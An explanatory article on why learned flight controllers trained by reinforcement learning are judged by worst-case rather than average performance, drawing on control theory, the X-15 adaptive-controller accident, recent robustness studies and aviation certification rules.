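# Worst-case robustness in reinforcement learning controllers for aircraft and other safety-critical systems

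## What is a learned flight controller, and what can differ between the simulator and the aircraft?

A flight controller is the part of an aircraft that reads the sensors and adjusts the control surfaces and engines to hold the attitude, course or speed set by a pilot or mission plan. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. In a learned controller, a computer finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, through a method called reinforcement learning. The rule is called the policy and is normally a neural network. The aircraft being controlled, including its actuators and sensors, is called the plant.

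Researchers have flown learned controllers on small drones, a business jet and fighters. The simulated aircraft never quite matches the real one, so a policy that flies well in simulation may fly badly on the real aircraft. Worst-case robustness concerns how badly the policy could perform across all plausible differences between the two.

### Feedback and the layers of flight control

A closed-loop controller measures the aircraft's state, compares it with the target, acts on the difference and repeats this many times a second. An open-loop controller plays back a fixed list of commands regardless of the aircraft's state, so it can't correct for a gust. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed loop as stable if a trajectory that starts near the target stays near it. Under the stronger definition, asymptotic stability, the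 trajectory also converges to the target. Stability depends on both the aircraft and the controller, so the same controller can be stable on one aircraft and unstable on another.

Flight control is usually layered. An inner loop keeps the aircraft steady by holding its rotation rates or its attitude (roll and pitch angles). A slower outer loop follows a path, and a guidance layer above both determines where the aircraft should go.

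A learned policy can take over any of these. Konatala, Milz and colleagues put one in the innermost loop of a Cessna Citation II business jet, where it tracked pitch and roll rates with the elevator, ailerons and rudder (*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, 2024). At the German Aerospace Center, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues kept a conventional attitude controller for a simulated drone and added a learned correction on top, assuming that an outer loop controls airspeed and altitude (*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, 2026). Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues trained a network to keep a small drone on a path (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, 2025). For guidance, agents trained in simulation now fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range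 combat trials (Halldale, *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, 2026). The US military research agency DARPA (2026) has an AI agent flying an F-16 with its core software unchanged, so the jet's original control laws presumably still run underneath. The pilot can take back control with a switch.

Some designs replace the layers with a single network. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) flew a drone whose network maps a camera-based estimate of the target's position directly to throttle and control surfaces, bypassing the autopilot. It intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in real flight. The appeal of this approach is performance. *Model-Free versus Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Fixed-Wing UAV Attitude Control* (Olivares, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) cites drone-racing research in which splitting one task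 between two loops gave worse solutions than optimising the whole task at once. The disadvantage is that a bad output reaches the elevator without passing through any conventional controller, whereas in a layered design a bad guidance command still passes through an inner loop that keeps the aircraft upright.

### How training produces a policy

For example, the policy that controls the path-following drone of Marquis and colleagues receives an observation every 0.04 seconds of simulated flight. The observation includes how far position, attitude and rotation rates are from their reference values, the last command, and how close each actuator is to its limit. The policy then outputs an action, which here is a small change to the elevator, aileron, rudder and throttle settings. The simulator computes where the aircraft goes next and a reward, a single number for how well that step went.

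The policy learns to maximize a reward that the designer chooses. In this case, the policy earns up to 0.5 points per step for keeping each of the three position errors small, up to 0.2 for each attitude error and up to 0.1 for each rotation-rate error. The points shrink exponentially as the error grows. The policy loses points for commands near an actuator's limit and for abrupt changes of command. The second penalty is there because, as Marquis and colleagues note, learned policies often switch the controls from one extreme to the other, which wears out actuators and works less well in practice than in simulation.

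The return is the sum of the rewards over a flight. Most training programs give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one. This factor sets how far ahead the policy plans. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999. At their 50 commands per second, that moves the point at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one from about 1.4 seconds ahead to about 14.

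The policy update comes last. Both projects use proximal policy optimisation, which collects a batch of simulated flights, estimates which actions led to a better return than expected, and adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more likely. It limits how much each update can change the policy, because a large change based on a noisy batch can undo earlier learning. It then repeats the process with a new batch. Training happens in simulation because it takes a great many flights and the early ones go badly.

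Training raises the average score. Vernade and colleagues write the standard objective as an expectation over starting conditions and the randomness of the dynamics. Crashes lower this average only in proportion to how often they occur and how many points each one subtracts.

### Frozen before flight, or still learning in the air

Most projects freeze the network's weights before take-off, but others let the controller keep adjusting itself in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls these learned AI and learning AI, and wants separate methods of safety assurance for each. With frozen weights, engineers can test on the ground exactly the function that will fly. If the controller keeps learning, they can test only the learning procedure, because the policy it will produce in flight does not exist yet. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*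 quotes the agency's concern that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

In the Citation flights, for example, the controller began each trial with no information about the aircraft, spent 20 to 25 seconds estimating how it responds, and then learned to control it. Konatala and colleagues marked 5 of 21 trials as failures. In two of the five, the estimate had inverted signs, and in one of those the commands were inverted too. All five failures were among the first ten trials, which alternated between learning and control. The eleven later trials ran both continuously, and all met the specification. The team also corrected other problems along the way, such as learning phases that were too short, so the improvement can't be attributed to continuous learning and control alone.

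NASA and Boeing had earlier tested a neural network that adapted in flight on a modified F-15, with mixed results. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network improved pitch control in tests involving structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional roll oscillations in which the pilot's own corrections added to the motion. Later refinements improved the results considerably.

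A policy can still adapt after its weights are frozen. Raguse and colleagues give their policy a short history of observations, from which it can infer what sort of aircraft it is flying and respond accordingly. A policy without memory has to use one compromise for every aircraft it might fly, so it tends to be cautious.

### What can differ on the real aircraft

The first possible difference is in the aircraft's mass and how it is distributed. Fuel, cargo and passengers change the weight and shift the centre of gravity, and moving the centre of gravity aft makes an aircraft less stable in pitch. The simulator's figures may be rough even for an empty aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated their drone's resistance to rotation by treating the fuselage as a box and the wing as a flat plate. They also set one coupling term to zero, while acknowledging that its real value is not zero.

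The simulator and the aircraft can also differ in their aerodynamic coefficients, the numbers that convert airspeed, angle of attack and surface deflection into forces and moments. The interceptor team fitted theirs to data from three flights. Such fits are good near the conditions flown. At steep attitudes, Olivares and colleagues point out, lift and drag stop behaving linearly and motion about one axis disturbs the others. Van Hamersveld and colleagues did not model the aircraft beyond the stall and instead rewarded the policy for staying away from the stall. Another gap is flight close to the ground, which is part of every landing. According to *FALCON-S* (2026), which presents a simulator for that regime, earlier learning studies of fixed-wing aircraft all assumed free air.

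Actuators lag behind their commands and saturate, meaning they reach their limit. Sensors add noise and delay. Marquis and colleagues gave the simulated airspeed sensor on a drone that flies at 21 metres per second a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and delayed commands by up to one time step. By contrast, the Citation simulator in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) had actuator lag and saturation but perfect sensors. Delay can also make a target appear to be in the wrong place. On the interceptor, camera detections arrive late and the software combines them with the aircraft's current attitude, which causes this error if the aircraft has rotated in the meantime.

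Weather and damage can also differ between the simulator and the aircraft. Simulators commonly model wind as a steady flow plus random turbulence. Marquis and colleagues sampled steady winds of 3 to 7 metres per second from any direction. When Olivares and colleagues tested turbulence and gusts separately, learned controllers had a smaller advantage over a standard hand-tuned one than earlier work had suggested. Ice on a wing reduces lift, adds drag and makes the wing stall sooner. Damage can have the same effects on only one side of the aircraft, or remove a control surface.

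### Fixed differences and changing ones

Differences between the simulator and the aircraft can change at different rates. A slightly twisted wing or a wrong inertia figure stays the same for the life of an airframe. Payload stays roughly constant during a flight. Fuel burns off over hours, ice can build up in minutes, flaps extend in seconds, and gusts and actuator jams can happen suddenly. On the Citation, extending the flaps to 40 degrees made the roll response oscillate slightly, even though the controller was relearning throughout.

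It matters whether a difference is constant, because engineers can measure a constant difference on the ground, or a policy with memory can infer it early in the flight. A fast-changing difference may have changed again before either method has worked. Raguse and colleagues similarly note that the guarantees of conventional adaptive control typically assume uncertain parameters that are constant or change slowly. Marquis and colleagues address this by limiting both the size of each aerodynamic error and how much it can change from one step to the next, using bounds taken from flight data. If the permitted change is zero, the error is fixed for the flight. Allowing change can't make the worst case less severe, because the error can still stay constant.

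### The uncertainty set and the stability margin

A claim about "every plausible difference" requires a list of which differences count, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it in general as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, where a transition probability is the chance of reaching a given next state from the present state and action. A simple version includes every model within some distance $\epsilon$ of the probabilities estimated from data. For an aircraft, the set is more often a table of ranges for quantities such as mass, sensor delay and the error in each estimated aerodynamic coefficient. A guarantee over the set covers only what is in it, so if the set assumes the aircraft is flying far from the ground, the guarantee doesn't cover landing.

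An older measure of the same kind of tolerance is the stability margin: how much the gain or the delay of a control loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. Gain here means how strongly the loop reacts to an error. Suppose a controller commands a roll rate equal to $k$ times the error in bank angle $\varphi$, and the command takes effect after a delay $\tau$. The error then obeys

$$\dot{\varphi}(t) = -k\,\varphi(t-\tau),$$

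and it dies away exactly when $k$ is positive and $k\tau < \pi/2$, about 1.57. With $k = 2$ per second and $\tau = 0.1$ seconds the product is 0.2. The gain could grow almost eightfold, or the delay could reach 0.79 seconds, before the aircraft began to rock from side to side without settling. If the gain doubles, the tolerable delay halves. Real loops contain more lag than this and have much less room. The classical calculation also assumes a linear loop, which a neural network is not, so for a learned controller engineers must either approximate the network around one flight condition at a time or add gain and delay in simulation until something goes wrong.

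### Three ways to score a policy

Write $\theta$ for one complete set of conditions (this mass, these coefficients, that delay) and $R(\pi,\theta)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ under them. Expected performance is the mean over an assumed probability distribution $D$ of conditions:

$$J_{\text{mean}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\,[R(\pi,\theta)].$$

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, for example the worst 5%. If $q_\alpha$ is the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of cases fail to exceed, then

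$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\,[R(\pi,\theta)\mid R(\pi,\theta)\le q_\alpha],$$

with the proviso that where many cases tie, one simply averages the lowest $\alpha$ of them. Worst-case performance needs no distribution, only the uncertainty set $U$:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in U} R(\pi,\theta).$$

The three can disagree. Take two invented policies and 100 equally likely conditions:

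| Policy | Mean | CVaR (worst 5%) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scores 100 in 99 conditions, 20 in one | 99.2 | 84 | 20 |
| B: scores 95 in 90 conditions, 60 in ten | 91.5 | 60 | 60 |

Policy A has the better mean and CVaR but the worse minimum. CVaR is still an average, so four good results out of five offset most of the bad one. Whether that matters depends on whether a score of 20 means a rough ride or a lost aircraft.

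CVaR also has a worst-case interpretation. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it equals the mean under the most damaging reweighting of the assumed distribution that makes no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. At $\alpha = 5\%$, an opponent could make bad cases up to twenty times as common but could not add new ones. At $\alpha = 100\%$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum over the cases in the distribution.

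The worst case in the last formula is taken only over $\theta$. For each $\theta$, $R(\pi,\theta)$ is an average over whatever remains random, such as gusts. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the parameters, which robust methods address, from randomness inherent in the process, which methods such as CVaR address. A policy can therefore have a good worst-case score over all masses and coefficients and still lose the aircraft in an unlucky gust. To cover gusts in the worst case, the designer has to include the wind in $U$ instead of averaging over it.

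## Why is good average performance not enough for an aircraft?

The case for judging a flight controller by more than its average score rests on five premises:

- An average can hide a rare disaster.
- A crash is permanent. A simulator resets after one, and an airline can't.
- Nobody knows the probabilities of the variations. Engineers may be confident that an elevator will have between half and twice its modelled effect and still have no idea how often each value occurs.
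- An airframe with an unlucky parameter keeps it on every flight.
- Many aircraft fly the same controller, so one flaw can strike a whole fleet at once.

The conclusion is that a learned controller should perform acceptably across the whole uncertainty set before anyone relies on it in an aircraft. Some premises support this conclusion much better than others, and a small example helps to tell them apart.

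### An average that favours the wrong controller

Let $x$ be an aircraft's pitch error, and suppose that without control it grows by 20% every time step. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, with $u = -kx$, so

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + b\,u(t) = (1.2 - bk)\,x(t).$$

Here $b$ is how strongly the elevator acts. The simulator assumes $b = 1$, but on real aircraft it is between 0.5 and 2. Each step multiplies the error by the closed-loop factor $1.2 - bk$, and the error shrinks to zero only if that factor is between −1 and 1.

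A gain of $k = 1.2$ removes the whole error in one step at $b = 1$, where the factor is zero. At $b = 2$ the factor is −1.2, so every correction overshoots and the error changes sign and grows. A gain of $k = 0.96$ leaves a factor of 0.24 at $b = 1$, but the size of its factor never exceeds 0.72 over the range, which is the lowest maximum any gain can achieve.

Take the sum of $x^2$ over ten steps ($t = 0$ to 9) as the cost, starting from $x(0) = 1$:

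| Gain | Cost at $b = 0.5$ | Cost at $b = 1$ | Cost at $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1.2$ | 1.56 | 1.00 | 84.9 |
| $k = 0.96$ | 2.07 | 1.06 | 2.07 |

Now suppose $b$ is 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise 1. The average cost is about $1 + 83.9p$ for the higher gain and $1.06 + 1.01p$ for the lower one, and the two are equal at $p \approx 0.00074$. If $b = 2$ occurs less often than about 7 times in 10,000, the higher gain is better on average because its cost is 6% lower on ordinary flights, even though it diverges when $b = 2$.

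The same result holds when the designer can choose any gain, not just one of two. The gain with the lowest average cost is above 1.1 whenever $p$ is below about 11 in 10,000, and any gain above 1.1 makes the system diverge at $b = 2$.

### The horizon and the price of a crash

The threshold moves a great deal with the number of steps over which the designer adds up the cost:

| Steps | Cost of the diverging flight | The average favours $k = 1.2$ if $p$ is below |
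|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.8 | 62 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 84.9 | 7.4 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 3,338 | 18 in a million |
| 50 | 188 million | 3 in 10 billion |

At 50 commands per second, 50 steps is one second of flight. Over any realistic horizon, the average cost in this example is therefore high enough to rule out the dangerous gain, but only because the squared error grows without limit. A real aircraft would hit the ground or break up, so the simulated flight ends there and receives whatever penalty the designer has assigned to a crash.

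If a crashed flight costs $C$ in total, the ten-step threshold becomes roughly $0.061/(C-2)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, the diverging gain has the better average cost until $p$ reaches about 6 in 100,000. To reject that gain whenever $p$ exceeds one in a billion, the designer would have to set $C$ at about 61 million, compared with a cost of 1 for a perfect flight.

In practice, rewards often penalize failure much less than this. Under the reward of Marquis and colleagues, a lost drone mostly misses the accuracy points it would have earned, which limits the penalty at each step. A similar limit of 1 per step in the example would make $C = 10$ over ten steps and raise the threshold to 77 in 10,000, ten times the original figure.

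*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) makes the same calculation for a self-driving car. If a company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, it does better to keep the car off the road unless the car causes fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

A decision theorist could reply that the average already accounts for crashes if they carry the right penalty. In the example, when $p$ is known and $C$ is large enough, the safe gain has the best average. So the premises that averages hide disasters and that crashes are permanent justify a very large penalty for a crash, but they don't by themselves justify a guarantee over every $b$ in the range.

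The missing step in the argument is that the probabilities are unknown. At the original threshold of 7 in 10,000, the designer has to know whether $b = 2$ occurs in five of every 10,000 aircraft or in ten. Measuring 1,000 aircraft would not settle this, because if the true rate equalled the threshold, there would be a 48% chance of finding no such aircraft. Since a crash can't be undone, an aircraft programme can't learn how often a rare failure happens by letting it happen, as an online shop can.

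Worst-case analysis also requires judgement, because someone has to choose 2 as the upper limit for $b$. Even with the gain of 0.96, the system diverges once $b$ exceeds about 2.29. But engineers often know how large a quantity can get (a tank holds only so much fuel) when they can't reliably estimate how often it gets that large.

The premise about unlucky airframes is weaker than it looks. Suppose 7 in 10,000 airframes have $b = 2$ for life and diverge on their first flight. A fleet of 1,000 would lose less than one aircraft to this fault on average. If $b$ were instead drawn at random before each flight, with the same chance of being 2, the fleet would lose about half its aircraft over 1,000 flights each. Inspectors can also look for a permanent fault.

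A fixed parameter does add danger when the failure also needs a trigger, such as a gust. An airframe with a 1% chance of crashing on each flight will almost certainly crash within 1,000 flights. If only 7 in 10,000 airframes are like this and the rest are safe, the fleet average is 7 crashes per million flights, which badly understates the risk to a crew assigned to one of those airframes.

Sharing one controller across a fleet doesn't change the expected number of crashes. Suppose each of 1,000 aircraft has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing in a given year. The fleet loses one aircraft a year on average, whether the aircraft crash independently or all together. If crashes are independent, the operator can ground the fleet after the first one and look for the cause, but a simultaneous failure leaves no time for that. Sharing a controller is therefore a reason to treat a flaw in it as a larger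 disaster, and to distrust a good safety record as evidence that no such flaw exists.

### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

The two-gain example averages over different aircraft. In much of control theory, the designer instead treats the model of the plant as exact and averages only over disturbances and sensor noise. The standard method of this kind is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes a linear plant, normally distributed noise and a cost that is quadratic in the errors and commands, and it yields the controller with the lowest average cost. That controller consists of a filter, which estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and a set of gains that act on the estimate.

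Control theorists already knew that if the controller can measure the full state directly, the optimal gains guarantee stability margins, including a factor of two in gain. In 1978 John Doyle proved by counterexample that no such guarantee holds once the filter is in the loop.

His plant has two states, one sensor and one actuator. Let $q$ be the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and $\sigma$ the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The optimal control gains are proportional to $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and the optimal filter gains to $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

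$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $d$ and $f$ equal 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model makes the plant unstable. Increasing $q$ or $\sigma$ can make this tolerance arbitrarily small. The controller has the lowest average cost on the exact plant, but that cost contains no term for errors in the model, so nothing in the optimisation preserves a margin for them. An LQG controller may still be robust, but Doyle's proof means that designers have to check the margins of each one.

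Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Seiler (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning, so a learner that searches directly over policies will converge on Doyle's fragile controller if it has unlimited data. More data therefore brings the policy closer to optimal without making it safer.

Two obvious remedies reduce the margin on this plant: adding disturbances during training, and changing the reward to penalise errors more heavily or control effort less. These correspond to raising $\sigma$ and $q$ in the formula, respectively. Training with noise doesn't prepare a policy for a wrong model, but randomly varying the actuator's gain during training did restore the margin. Seiler found the same pattern in a four-state model of a flexible structure, where the learner could not represent the LQG controller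 but still settled on a policy with small margins.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96. The controller kept raising its own gain until the loop was about to oscillate, then held it there, because a high gain made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way in thin and thick air. The MH-96 was not a neural network and was not trained to maximise an average, but its designers also gave up stability margin for performance, and its record was very good before it contributed to the aircraft's destruction.

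NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights with the MH-96. Pilots considered it better than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, where conditions changed the most. In a simulator, engineers varied two stability coefficients so widely that nobody could have flown the aircraft unaided, but the handling was still acceptable when the MH-96 worked near its intended gain.

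The MH-96's weakness was in the actuators, which could move the control surfaces no faster than 26 degrees per second. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no movement for roll. The resulting signals also masked the oscillation that the MH-96 used to adjust its gain, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. On two flights before the accident, pilots briefly lost control in roll for this reason.

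In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight, on November 15, 1967. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. The aircraft drifted off its heading while a ground controller told the pilot, Major Michael Adams, that he was looking good. Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at full speed. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking up, and Adams was killed.

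Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. NASA had earlier identified the same saturation problem that appeared on the two previous flights. But the controller was one cause among several. The experiment had not gone through environmental testing, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Switching off the MH-96 when Adams went to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, similarly trace the loss to electrical, flight control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

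*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 reanalysis by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, put more weight on the control law. It simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness on one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. With a modern adaptive controller whose stability proof accounts for actuator limits, it completed the flight despite the same fault.

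Dydek and colleagues also say that a modern design would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. One simulated fault is not enough evidence for that claim. The 80% figure is an assumption, and their simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never recovered from its spin, although the real one did.

The accident illustrates that a controller's tolerance of one kind of problem is little guide to its tolerance of another. The MH-96 coped with very large aerodynamic errors but failed under a combination of saturated actuators and a rare flight condition. The accident doesn't settle whether designers should optimise an average or a worst case, since the MH-96 did neither. It is also a single case. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

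### Searching for the conditions where an agent fails

When a learned policy runs in a simulator, researchers can deliberately search for cases where it performs badly. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, using agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. The agents matched human performance on average over randomly generated mazes. The team then optimised the maze layout to make the agents fail, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

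Maze agents are very different from flight controllers, but two of the findings matter for aircraft. First, the mazes that caused failures were simple, so a designer who tested only the conditions that look hard to a person could have missed them. Second, mazes that caused one agent to fail also caused others to fail, including agents with significantly different network architectures. In a fleet with a shared controller, the same conditions could therefore cause failures in every aircraft, and installing two differently built networks in an aircraft may not protect it if both learned from similar data.

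Uesato and colleagues found rare failures without changing the conditions. They trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random starting positions. To find the falls faster, they trained a second network to predict them, using records from earlier in the same agent's training, when it fell more often. When they used this predictor to choose starting positions, they needed a median of 33 attempts to produce a fall. In a driving simulator, the median dropped from 1,000 attempts to 5. DeepMind (2019), summarizing both projects, reported that failures that would have taken days to uncover, or gone unnoticed, were found in minutes.

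The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this condition, which held in both of their simulators.

A search for the lowest score can also find conditions that no controller could handle, such as a gust too strong for any elevator to counter. The low score then reflects the weather more than the policy. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), which studies controllers for computer networks, addresses this by searching for the largest gap between the controller's performance and the best achievable performance under the same conditions. In the two-gain example, the best gain for $b = 2$ is 0.6, with a cost of 1. The avoidable cost is therefore 83.9 for the gain of 1.2 and 1.07 for the gain of 0.96.

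### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Current agents are still fragile in this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), policies trained under nominal conditions beat a conventional baseline controller under those conditions but did not generalise well. Rotating the spacecraft's inertia about one axis, as an unevenly placed load might, degraded their performance the most, and the baseline tolerated this change better. However, the fully learned controllers were consistently more robust than the baseline at low values of one of the other parameters.

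*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for simulated running and hopping robots. A competing method, PolyGRAD, scored slightly higher with the physics used in training but was less robust to changes in friction, gravity or the robot's mass.

*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a camera-guided drone that flies through a moving gap. Its policy succeeded 99.3% of the time in the training simulator and 81% in a more realistic one, and it failed on two of the ten real flights that the team counted. In both failures, the gap's motion was within the range that the drone had handled on other flights, so nobody could have predicted them from how fast or how far the gap moved. The team suspects a remaining mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics, but ten flights are too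 few to distinguish that from perception errors or a bad starting position.

The average reward can even rank policies in the wrong order. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), policies learned to swing a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. Training randomised the physical parameters, either at full range from the start or with a range that widened gradually. Both policies reached the target in all 100 trials under clean conditions and again under moderate disturbance. Under severe disturbance:

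| Randomisation in training | Mean reward (higher is better) | Trials that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually widened | −2,353 | 88 of 100 |
| Full range from the start | −2,155 | 0 of 100 |

According to the published results, the policy with the better average never succeeded. But the results also list an average time to reach the target for that policy, so either the success count uses a stricter criterion than the timing or one of the entries is wrong.

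### Variation between training runs

Averages also hide differences between policies from the same training program. Training starts from random network weights and uses random exploration, so a different random seed gives a different policy. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two common algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, 100 times each. One was proximal policy optimisation, which was also used to train the path-following and interceptor drones.

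On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the proximal policy optimisation runs failed, with scores near zero. The usual ways of reporting results hide this. Many papers give a confidence interval for the mean, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, however many of them fail. Others give the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, but on the pendulum task that range excluded the cluster of failed runs. The standard deviation is a good summary when results follow a bell curve, but only about 32% of the results were consistent with one. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs instead.

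For a policy with frozen weights, this variation is probably the easiest of the problems described here to manage. The developer can train many policies, discard the failures on the ground and fly one of the good ones. That policy may still have an untested weakness, and a published average over 100 runs doesn't measure its individual performance. If a controller learns in the air, like the one on the Cessna Citation, the developer can't discard a bad run beforehand.

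Restricting what the learner can do makes results more consistent between training runs. In the re-entry experiments, one design let the policy adjust a conventional controller's gains only within bounds. Its results varied much less from run to run than the unrestricted policies' results did. Its best performance was lower than theirs but still better than the baseline.

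## How does the severity of a failure decide whether to optimise the average or the worst case?

Aviation regulators grade failures by how much harm they would do, and they allow more harmful failures less often. For large aeroplanes, the grades appear in 14 CFR 25.1309 in the US and in CS 25.1309, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA's August 2024 rewrite brought the US version close to the European one.

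The same grades can help a designer choose what to optimise. Average performance is a sensible objective if the worst plausible outcome of a bad policy is wasted fuel, but if that outcome is a lost aircraft, the designer needs a limit that holds across the whole uncertainty set. Aviation rules already use both approaches, sometimes for the same system.

### Severity and allowed probability

Regulators grade the failure condition, meaning the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, so the same broken part can have different grades on different aircraft. The legal text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), sets the limits in words such as "remote". The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), adds approximate numbers:

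| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less | B |
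| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | A |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the combined operating life of all aircraft of that type.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. The target therefore depends on a round guess at the number of conditions. The FAA still uses it because the safety record has been acceptable, but warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates the failure can occur.

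The probabilities in the table are averages. The FAA defines them as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's total flight hours. Many safe hours on some aircraft can therefore offset a dangerous hour on another.

### Single failures and design errors

Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers have to assume that any one component can fail on any flight. The FAA allows an exception when any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen, but it doesn't accept probability calculations as support for that judgement.

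Several failures count as one if the designer can't show that they are independent. For example, three flight computers running the same neural network protect an aircraft against a burnt-out processor, but not against the network responding to some unusual state by commanding full nose-down, because all three will give the same command.

A flaw like this is a design error, which is in every copy from the start and causes trouble whenever the triggering conditions occur. Engineers can measure how often a physical part wears out, but a design error doesn't develop through wear. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a planned process of setting requirements, checking them and testing the result. The process has to be more rigorous when a malfunction would be more severe. The software standard DO-178 defines the levels from A to E in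 the table. A level describes how carefully a team developed the software and doesn't imply a particular failure probability.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a neural network that identifies which lamp is connected to an aircraft computer from the lamp's electrical characteristics. The network needs level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. If it fails to recognise any cabin lamps, there is no safety consequence, because the emergency lights still work. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous. If the network misclassifies another device as a lamp, powering that device could start a fire, which would be catastrophic.

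### Average risk and specific risk

The average risk across flights can be acceptable while one particular flight is very dangerous. EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014) defines specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". The main concern is that an aircraft may fly while one failure away from a catastrophe without anyone knowing.

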